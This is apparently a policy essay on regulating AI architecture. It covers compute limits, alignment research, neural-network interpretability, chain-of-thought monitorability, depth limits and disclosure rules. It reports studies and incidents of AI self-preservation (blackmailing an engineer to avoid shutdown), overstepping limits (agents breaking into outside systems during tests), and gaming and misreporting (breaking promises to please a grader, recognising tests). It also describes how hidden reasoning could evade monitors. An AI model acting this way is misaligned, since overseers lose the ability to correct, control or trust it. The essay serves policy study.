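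### Limits that shrink

If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall 81-fold in four years. A model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, close to the level below which the MIRI draft requires no oversight. Aguirre's cap would also become less effective. He says governments can lower it, but admits that computing could eventually stop being a useful measure and that his plan would mainly buy time.

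Lower limits are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to keep working as the limit falls, partly because so few companies can make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

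Hidden chips matter much more for MIRI's limit than for Aguirre's. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would take more than three years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but only about 28 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors would therefore also need sales records, informants and other evidence to enforce the lower limit. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to find the hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement.

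MIRI proposes to stop the research that causes hardware requirements to fall. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But they warn that AI able to automate much of this research could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people run existing models, which the draft tries to avoid because that would be more invasive.

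## The objection that safety does not come from the architecture

Critics object to architecture requirements for opposing reasons. Some think developers can make today's kind of system safe, so a rule favouring another design would waste effort. Others think nobody knows how to make any design safe, so a government that approved one would give people false assurance. Advocates of restriction need a separate reply to each group. If Bengio proved that nobody can make current agents safe, he would answer the first group, but the second would agree with him and ask why Scientist AI is any better.

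### Aligning the systems companies are likely to build

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should focus on "prosaic AGI", which developers would build from known techniques and more computing power, without new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance that developers would build AGI this way at more than 10%. That looks much more likely now that the leading general-purpose systems all use deep learning.

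He thought researchers could start without knowing a system's details, because the alignment methods under discussion depended only weakly on details such as its architecture. Even if every possible design needed a completely different method, waiting would gain them little. If the most likely design had a 25% chance of being the one companies choose, knowing the choice in advance would make researchers' work at most four times as useful as starting on that design now.

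Christiano did not think prosaic AGI was safe. He wrote that no alignment method was ready to use, and imagined someone using reinforcement learning to create an automated company that maximises its profit. Its shareholders might benefit at first, but a much more capable version could become more powerful than its owners and the police. He also accepted that people would have to rely on coordination if alignment turned out to be infeasible, but he thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence of this before they seriously moved to a different approach. So he left room for restricting designs, but only after researchers had tried to align the current ones and learned why they couldn't.

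This group can now cite results. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). *Alignment is not solved*, a blog post about research at Anthropic, argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as good as a person could too. It adds that Claude already writes almost all of the research code.

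Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a test of this idea. Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery, and for each kind found a fix that improved the scores without making the model less capable. Anthropic also tested the fixes on evaluations Claude had not seen during its research, and had a monitoring agent read every method before Claude tried it.

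These results show that training can reduce a failure once there is a benchmark for it. The dispute over AGI is mostly about failures that have no benchmark. Hubinger praises current models but remains very worried about future ones.

### No design to approve

Yudkowsky has long been much more pessimistic. In a September 2021 discussion, he said the main obstacle was technical rather than social. Even if the leading companies cooperated, he expected someone else to build AGI three months to two years after them. He thought preventing this would take a very powerful system, and that aligning one in that time would be too hard.

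Yudkowsky also criticised Christiano for reasoning as though training a system for some behaviour produces that behaviour. Yudkowsky expects training to produce something that mostly matches the intended behaviour but has many strange exceptions. If so, a method that builds a powerful system out of weaker ones could carry their exceptions into the powerful system.

His picture of AGI also explains how approval could mislead people. He expects a system that becomes more powerful with more computing resources, and a long period in which it is safe only up to a certain level. If a regulator approved a design after testing it at a modest scale, and a rival or a thief then ran it on a hundred times as many chips, the architecture would still match the approved design, but the tests would provide little evidence of its safety. The MIRI draft agreement limits computing instead, also on the view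 that there is no safe design to approve.

A regulator could avoid some of this false assurance by approving individual trained models, each for a specific use and scale. That would be closer to licensing a product than to approving an architecture, and it would still depend on tests that Yudkowsky doesn't trust.

The claim that no known design is safe is fairly easy to defend, because nobody has convincing evidence that any design would be safe at the scale of AGI. Showing that nobody can align prosaic AGI at all would be much harder because, as Christiano pointed out, proving a problem unsolvable requires ruling out every way that anyone might solve it. Yudkowsky needs only the first claim to oppose an approved list, and that claim supports stopping development more broadly rather than leaving companies free to choose.

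### One network at four stages of training

Whether a rule about architecture could work depends partly on how much training alone can change a system's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four snapshots of one network, taken during a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to increase the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or what its grader, the automated process that scored its work, would reward.

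These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a snapshot on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies then write code in different styles, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

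The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers paired the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, and paired those three against one another. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot and compared them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later snapshots sided more with the grader, while results for the pairings without a grader changed much less. So the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's wishes.

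They also tried something more serious. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
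|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it might do very well on a test it recognised as measuring honesty. When given none of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

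This is good evidence, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The trend was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on fake documents could also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not intend.

The result supports restricting architecture in the wide sense, which includes training, but not in the narrow sense. All four snapshots are the same network, so under a list of approved layers, the one that broke its promise 87% of the time would have had the same status as the earlier ones. A rule about training could at least limit the process that seems to have caused the change. For instance, Bengio's requirement of consequence invariance would forbid reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes.

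The study didn't compare different networks, so it doesn't show that layers never matter. Developers also may not have to give up reinforcement learning, because they could take the same measurements during training and correct the grader when the trend appears. Companies normally add safety training before they release a model, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader can satisfy a safety grader too without its goal changing.

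### How far alignment training carries over

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways to prevent this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

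| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

The last result is surprising because the AI in those conversations only gives advice about someone else's dilemma, whereas in the tests it has to act itself. The conversations also contained 28 times less text than the larger set of examples, yet the model trained on them did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on situations like the tests had improved the test scores without reducing general misbehaviour.

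In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues wrote stories about AIs acting well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training a model on this material cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted when the researchers ran further reinforcement learning for harmlessness on models trained on constitutional documents.

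Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. The researchers think that when the model had to act as an agent, it therefore relied on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports Bengio's suspicion that imitating human writing can give a model bad goals. But it also suggests a much easier remedy than his, since Anthropic added good stories to the data instead of rewriting all of it.

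Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey was describing what often happens, and Kutasov and colleagues found a few kinds of training that carried over well after trying several that didn't.

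It is also hard to tell from a test score whether training has worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, scored 0% on misalignment tests. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained that the model had recognised that it was being tested. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The models that Kutasov and colleagues experimented on had finished their initial training before the blackmail scenario became public, so they couldn't have memorised it, but they could still have guessed that it was a test.

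The results show that training has a large effect on behaviour, but that developers can't reliably predict which effects will carry over to a new situation. This unpredictability is a serious problem for the first group of critics, whose argument depends on current systems behaving well in untested situations. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is close to the problem in the o3 run.

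The objection also applies to rules about training. An inspector could read every detail of how a company trained a system and still not know how the system would behave. A rule in the wide sense therefore requires good reason to think that the permitted kind of training excludes the failure, as Bengio and colleagues have tried to show for their Predictor.

### Whether neural networks are opaque

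Several proposals assume that nobody can read what a neural network has learned. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace networks with code for this reason, and the MAGIC proposal would restrict the training of opaque models. Late in 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic challenged the assumption by studying individual neurons, the units inside a network that respond to certain patterns.

The usual view was that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped develop that view, now argues that researchers misread the evidence and that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026).

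Modern language models look even more readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly released model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He warns that the exact figures depend on how weak signals are treated and what counts as a single job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

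In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Their companion study had found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than software trained for the purpose, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. The tests also exposed a weakness in training as a safety measure, because most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it.

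Other researchers think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a person can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

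The size of the networks makes this harder. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's technical companion paper, that only a small share of a model's neurons matter much at any moment. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer made its predictions only 2.9% worse. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

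A large model with a million neurons has two million signals, one positive and one negative per neuron. If 3% of them remained unexplained, an inspector would still have 60,000 to examine. A dangerous behaviour might involve any of these, or come from a combination of neurons that are each harmless on their own.

The new work makes it much harder to say that neural networks are opaque by construction. This strengthens the first group's case, because developers may be able to inspect current systems instead of replacing them. But the work doesn't yet provide anything like the proof that Tegmark and Omohundro want, and the second group can reply that developers could find a bad goal without knowing how to remove it.

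Cammarata also offers some evidence that architecture affects how readable a network is. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After he retrained it with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced those features to help networks learn, so here the more readable design did not sacrifice performance. This supports preferring readable designs, though the experiment measured legibility in an image model, not whether an agent behaves well.

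### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several companies' agents broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems on three occasions, after an error in another organisation's test environment let them reach the internet. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its cybersecurity tests. In all the Claude incidents, the testers had deliberately left the models' cybersecurity safeguards off.

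Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the Claude incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company published a further report in October on unintended actions, both in its internal use of Claude and in tests.

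People who think current systems can be made safe can treat all this as a list of problems to fix. Companies can secure their test environments, train against the faults and watch their agents more closely. Anthropic announced changes to its practices within a month and planned an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Lindsey cites the incidents as one reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work more on explaining misbehaviour and catching it as it happens.

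Pessimists can answer that Anthropic had described both faults in documents about earlier models and had not managed to remove them. Companies also often didn't know what their agents were doing, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks good operations and real concern for safety could be enough if the problems are hard but within reach of Anthropic's methods. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

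Advocates of restriction can instead conclude that the trouble came from giving systems tasks to pursue and the means to act. A system that only predicts would not have broken into anything unless someone had connected it to a program that acts.

The case from the UK institute is the most informative of the Claude incidents because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Better containment would have limited the damage, but a leak in the test environment can't explain why the model behaved as it did. The incidents show that current training doesn't reliably keep a capable agent within its instructions. But they all involved agents built on language models, so they don't show whether another design would have done better. The safeguards were also off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a protected product would do the same.

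### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

If no single method is reliable, developers can combine several. Dung and Mai explain the advantage with some simple arithmetic. One method that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of only

0.1<sup>10</sup> = 10<sup>−10</sup>,

provided that their failures are independent and that harm requires all ten to fail. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%, and nine of them have added nothing.

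To see which is closer to the truth, they compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. These four show the range:

| Method | How it works | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours what they prefer | Very high capability; early deception; broad misbehaviour learned from a narrow task; answers that are hard to judge; dangerous generalisation |
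| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | The same, except that it should expose deception; also collusion between the AIs, and perhaps its cost |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | Early deception; dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Developers train a predictor without goals | High cost; possibly very high capability and collusion |

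The analysis is theoretical, tentative and not entirely consistent. For Scientist AI, the summary table lists very high capability as an open question, but the text lists it as a weakness.

The methods that companies can most easily add to current systems share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them may help much less than it seems. Debate and representation engineering complement each other far better, because the only weakness they clearly share is the problem Lindsey describes, that a system may generalise dangerously from its alignment training.

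Dung and Mai think Scientist AI avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on alignment training. That seems too generous, since its Predictor still has to generalise from its data and could learn a meaning of "harm" that leaves out an important case. But it would probably fail for different reasons from a model trained on human ratings, which makes it valuable as an extra safeguard even if it is not especially reliable. Suppose a company's existing method fails 10% of the time. Adding a second method that also fails 10% of the time, in the same cases, leaves the risk at 10%, while adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons reduces it to 3%.

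This counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path, because several imperfect methods combined could in principle be very safe. They can reply that a much more intelligent adversary would search for a plan that gets past every safeguard at once, so the failures would have a common cause. The argument from independent failures is therefore more convincing for moderately capable systems than for a superintelligence.

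It counts less clearly against a law that permits only one design. Several safeguards reduce the risk when they protect the same system, because all of them have to fail. Several designs in use side by side can increase it. If two companies build different AGIs, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 19%.

A government could require one design and also require monitoring, tests and secure hardware around it. The argument only rules out treating the approved design as a reason to drop those other safeguards.

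The case for research on several designs is stronger than the case for requiring one. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem in current models, developers could switch to agents that don't resist it. A government could fund that research without knowing which design is safest, but it would need to know much more before making one compulsory.

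## Whether rules should govern designs or results

A government that doesn't know which design is safest could specify the result it wants and leave the design to companies. Building codes contain both kinds of rule. A design rule might require the outside walls of a block of flats to be brick and at least 20 centimetres thick, while an outcome rule might require them to resist fire for an hour, whatever their material. An inspector can check the design rule with a tape measure, but that rule would forbid a new panel that resists fire for three hours. The outcome rule would allow the panel if somebody can measure its fire resistance.

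A wall's fire resistance is fairly easy to test. A laboratory builds a sample, heats it in a furnace and times how long it holds. Being tested doesn't change how the sample performs, and another wall of the same construction should behave much like it. An AI system is harder to test because it may recognise the test and act differently during it. It may also behave differently in situations the testers didn't try.

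### When each kind of rule works

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued in 2003 that the choice between design rules and outcome rules depends on what regulators know. Design rules work best when regulators know which technique prevents the harm and companies are similar enough to all use it. Outcome rules work best when regulators can measure the result reliably at a reasonable cost. When neither is true, Coglianese and Lazer suggest requiring each company to study its own risks, write a plan and follow it, as food producers do to prevent contamination.

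Outcome rules can fail because the harm appears late. New Zealand adopted an outcome-based building code in the early 1990s, and builders began using new kinds of cladding that seemed to comply. People discovered years later that tens of thousands of homes were leaking and rotting. Companies can also cheat on the measurement. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory because the company had programmed them to recognise the test and pollute less during it.

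AGI doesn't fit the conditions for either kind of rule very well. The leading companies build similar systems, which would make a design rule easier to apply, but nobody knows which design prevents a catastrophe, and nobody can safely measure whether a system would cause one. Readable reasoning is a better candidate for a design rule than most because it only has to keep evidence available, and companies already know how to build systems that do this to some extent.

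### Hubinger's outcome rule

Evan Hubinger co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to protect readable reasoning. In 2026 he proposed a way to protect it without a rule about architecture. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage undetected by their monitors. The monitors could rely on the chain of thought, the model's internal numbers or anything else, as long as the company used the same methods in practice.

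Hubinger chose this standard because he thinks companies' own safety arguments depend on it. In their risk reports, the most important argument is that their models can't yet do serious harm undetected. This is largely because models currently struggle to plan such harm without writing about it. He thinks latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could change this. Defenders of latent reasoning reply that interpretability methods will let people read it too, and his rule would give them a way to prove that.

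To apply the rule, testers give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while a monitor of about the same capability watches. They want to know whether the model could do the harmful task unnoticed, not whether it would choose to. A model might fail on purpose, so the testers have to bring out its full ability. Hubinger says that deciding how hard to push the model is probably the trickiest part, because pushing it much harder than real training does would make the test too strict.

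A company whose model failed could improve its monitors or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. The rule would also cover an ordinary transformer that had become good at reasoning without writing out its steps, which a limit on depth would not.

### The case for ruling out the design

A commenter replied that Hubinger's rule was better than no commitment, but defended a commitment not to train latent-reasoning models at all. The main argument was that Hubinger's rule leaves the decision until after a company has invested in the model. Suppose the company has spent a billion dollars, and its monitors catch 97% of the test sabotage when the target was 99%. Its researchers might argue that the testers pushed the model unrealistically hard, or that a little extra training has fixed the problem. Starting again with another architecture would cost another billion dollars. The commenter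 expected companies to have this argument over every new model, with strong incentives each time to read the evidence favourably.

Astra's release partly supports this. According to Constantin, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had warned against a race towards AI that people can't monitor. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports his assurance that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. OpenAI nevertheless released Astra knowing that its chain of thought was less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. But OpenAI also had evidence that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, and it had not promised to meet Hubinger's standard. The case shows that a company will accept a loss of readability in a finished model,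 but it doesn't show that OpenAI misread the tests.

The same commenter objected that monitoring tests cover only known behaviours. A chain of thought can reveal a motive that nobody had thought to test for, so a model could pass every test and still leave its overseers knowing much less than before. The commenter also worried that latent reasoning may make a model more likely to scheme, a risk that Hubinger's proposal doesn't address.

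A monitor's test results also mean little if the company doesn't run it. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the monitor had been switched on. An inspector enforcing Hubinger's rule would therefore have to check the company's everyday monitoring as well as its test results.

### Harm that takes several generations to appear

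Hubinger answered that it should be easier to remove a new design from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it makes monitoring worse. Without such evidence, people who want to keep the design can say the danger is speculative.

The commenter agreed that evidence would help, but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new architecture might make no immediate difference and only speed up later progress in reasoning without writing. Suppose the first model of each design can do ten-minute tasks this way, and that this doubles with each generation under the old design but triples under the new one:

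| Generation | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 4 | 80 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 5 | 2.7 hours | 13.5 hours |

These figures are invented, but they show why the evidence might be weak at first. The estimates for Astra varied too widely to distinguish 20 minutes from 30. By the fourth or fifth generation the difference would be obvious, but by then the company might have built its software, chips and research plans around the new design. The commenter therefore wanted to settle the matter before companies had invested much and while there was political interest.

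Hubinger's answer is convincing if a new design does a lot of harm quickly, and the commenter's if the harm builds up slowly. Companies could learn something in advance by training pairs of small models that differ only in architecture, though these may not show how the difference grows with scale. A ban might also exclude a design that turned out to be just as easy to monitor.

### Using both rules

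The commenter suggested combining the two. Companies would promise not to train latent-reasoning models and would also have to show that they could monitor the models they did train. The promise would remove much of the pressure on the monitoring tests, because fewer finished models would be likely to fail, and would give interpretability researchers more time. The tests would catch ordinary models that had become too good at reasoning without writing it down.

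Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind propose a more flexible combination in "The case for reasoning transparency", an essay published by the DeepMind Institute. In Davies and Bearman's summary, commitments or possibly regulation would keep companies using transparent architectures, and a developer that moved away from chain of thought would have to show that monitoring had not become worse. This could allow a latent-reasoning model, whereas the commenter's version would exclude it even if it passed every test.

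This reopens the argument over evidence but puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an unclear result would count against the new design. It would work best if someone outside the company judged the evidence and the developer had to make its case with a prototype before paying for a full-sized model.

### Disclosure as a middle course

Companies could also report what they are doing without promising to avoid any design or reach any score. The commenter was interested in this too, because a company has more reason to distort a test it has to pass than one whose result it only has to publish. Publishing results without a pass mark would also let testers use methods too uncertain to decide whether a company passes.

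Redwood Research published the most detailed proposal of this kind nine days after the first report on Astra's architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote it, had said that the report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim recounts. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that a company never sells. Covering prototypes should reveal a new design while it is still fairly easy to abandon.

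Companies would publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across these models, calculated by a public method, and say whether their agents exchange internal numbers. They could also report how much a new technique improves reasoning without writing compared with how much it improves the model overall. If reasoning without writing improved unusually fast, this would warn outsiders even if the architecture stayed secret. Outside experts would see the unedited results of monitoring tests, run their own tests and report publicly, perhaps every six months.

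Each company would also publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could hide reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitoring. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much computing power and how many researchers are devoted to such designs. A company that wrote down its standard of evidence before training a model would find it harder to relax the standard afterwards, which partly answers the worry about favourable readings.

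Davies and Bearman concentrate on what companies should measure. They scored 21 possible disclosures, consulted about ten researchers and chose at least one for each condition that monitoring depends on. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026:

| Disclosure | What it helps to show | Reported by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs to write in order to reason | Partly by all three |
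| A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Whether people can follow the text | Partly by all three |
| Several tests of faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the real reasoning | Partly by all three |
| The share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Whether monitoring works | Partly by all three |
| Results with and without the chain of thought | Whether reading the text helps | Fully by all three |

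They conclude that reporting everything is feasible because at least one company has reported each item. That is a little optimistic, since by their own scoring no company has fully reported four of the five. Information about architecture may be the hardest to get. They quote Anthropic as saying that it would generally seek to share such information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk, but that sharing it carries a high risk of accidental leaks.

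Davies and Bearman deliberately don't prescribe particular tests, so that companies can use better ones as they appear and have less reason to train for a fixed benchmark. But each company can then choose the test on which it looks best, and Davies and Bearman themselves complain that existing disclosures are hard to compare. A regulator could require one common test alongside each company's own.

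Disclosure also doesn't settle how to respond if the results are bad. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (September 2025), Delaney, Guest and Araujo proposed choosing between voluntary agreements among companies, national policy and international agreements according to the "monitorability tax", the cost to developers of keeping reasoning readable compared with the benefit to society. They recommend publishing monitoring results whatever the tax turns out to be. They also want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance now, so that a binding rule would be possible later, and outside researchers to study how to monitor new architectures in case these replace the existing ones.

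### Writing a limit on depth

A law against "neuralese" would be too vague to enforce, but a law could set a maximum opaque serial depth. The great advantage is timing, because a regulator could settle whether a model complies before anyone trains it. The measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose would catch some changes much better than others:

| Change | Effect on depth | Would a limit catch it? |
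|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in internal numbers for 1,000 steps | 1,000 times as deep | Yes |
| The model reasons in invented symbols with no human meaning | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps | Yes |
| The model runs all its layers twice for each token | Twice as deep | Only if the limit is tight |
| Training teaches the model to do several written steps in one pass | None | No |
| Reinforcement learning makes the text unreadable | None | No |
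| A company builds a deep model that only generates images | Can be large | Yes, though it may be harmless |

The last case needs an exemption, which Redwood Research's proposal already makes for specialised image generators. The two cases that a limit would miss need a rule about results, because nobody can identify them from a description of the architecture.

Choosing the number is also difficult. Open models that reason in text stay below 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that. A limit of 100,000 would exclude a model that took 1,000 latent steps, each 12,000 operations deep, for a total of 12 million. But it would allow a company to run the same 12,000-deep network eight times before each token. A limit of 20,000 would prevent even two runs.

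The tighter limit would soon affect ordinary models, though. If the depth of the deepest ones grew by the expected 22% a year, it would pass 20,000 in less than a year and 100,000 in about nine years. A regulator could raise the limit regularly, but companies would lobby over every increase. Even a fixed limit would give less protection each year as ordinary models got better at reasoning without writing it down.

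### Meeting the letter of the rule

A company could comply with a depth limit while defeating its purpose, especially by exploiting the definition of a readable step. Sheffield and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that turns its internal numbers into blocks of ordinary-looking text and back again between steps. All its reasoning technically passes through text, but the text only encodes the numbers. Their condition against treating tokens as some other kind of data is meant to exclude such systems.

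The exclusion is sensible, but it makes the rule less precise, because deciding which steps reset the depth count requires judgement. Sheffield and colleagues allow "reasonable" training on the chain of thought and exclude "egregious" forms that leave the model using words in ways "radically disconnected" from what it first learned. Researchers acting in good faith could probably agree on most cases, but a company's lawyers would have a reason to dispute the rest.

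Some models also adjust their own weights while answering a question, which could carry hidden information from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues count these adjustments towards depth, though they say that choice is debatable, and they don't count ordinary training between uses. A company that wanted a lower depth figure could argue that its adjustments were ordinary training.

Tax authorities face the same problem with schemes that follow a law's wording but defeat its purpose, so many countries have a general rule against tax avoidance. A depth law could similarly let a technical body reject an arrangement whose main effect was to hide reasoning. Companies would then be less sure, before training a model, that it would be allowed, though they could ask for a ruling in advance. A depth limit backed by such a body seems workable against full latent reasoning, which is very different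 from anything companies have openly released. It would work less well against small increases in depth.

### What the EU's rules depend on

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without approving or forbidding architectures. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computation.

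Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also document the architecture, but a latent-reasoning model is as legal as an ordinary transformer if its developer meets the same obligations. This approach is close to what Coglianese and Lazer recommend when regulators know neither the right design nor how to measure the result.

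A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Constantin reports that the code turns the disclosure Korbak and colleagues asked for in 2025 into a filing to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can learn from the filing that a company's models are becoming harder to monitor, and can ask what the company is doing about it. The regulator would have to argue that the company had failed to manage a serious risk, because it couldn't point to a forbidden design.

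### Regulating use instead of development

The AI Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. Some people think governments should regulate only the uses of AI. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that a model is a mathematical function that can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. It is also a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. He would hold people liable for harmful uses and require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. In some cases, they would also have to pass safety checks first. To prevent someone from making a dangerous pathogen with a DNA printer, he would secure the printers, which he considers a much smaller job than controlling the world's computers.

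Howard mainly fears concentrated power. If the only way to make a powerful model safe is to keep the public from using it directly, a few companies will have the full model and everyone else will have a restricted version. Criminals and governments will then try to steal the full model, and a licensing board could become one of the most powerful bodies in the world. He would prefer open models, so that many more people could find weaknesses and build defences.

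This is a serious objection to licensing, and to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to allow only systems proven safe. It applies less to a rule about readable reasoning, because companies can still let anyone download a model that reasons in text, as several already do. A depth limit would restrict how people build powerful models but not who may have them, although it couldn't stop someone from modifying an open model after downloading it.

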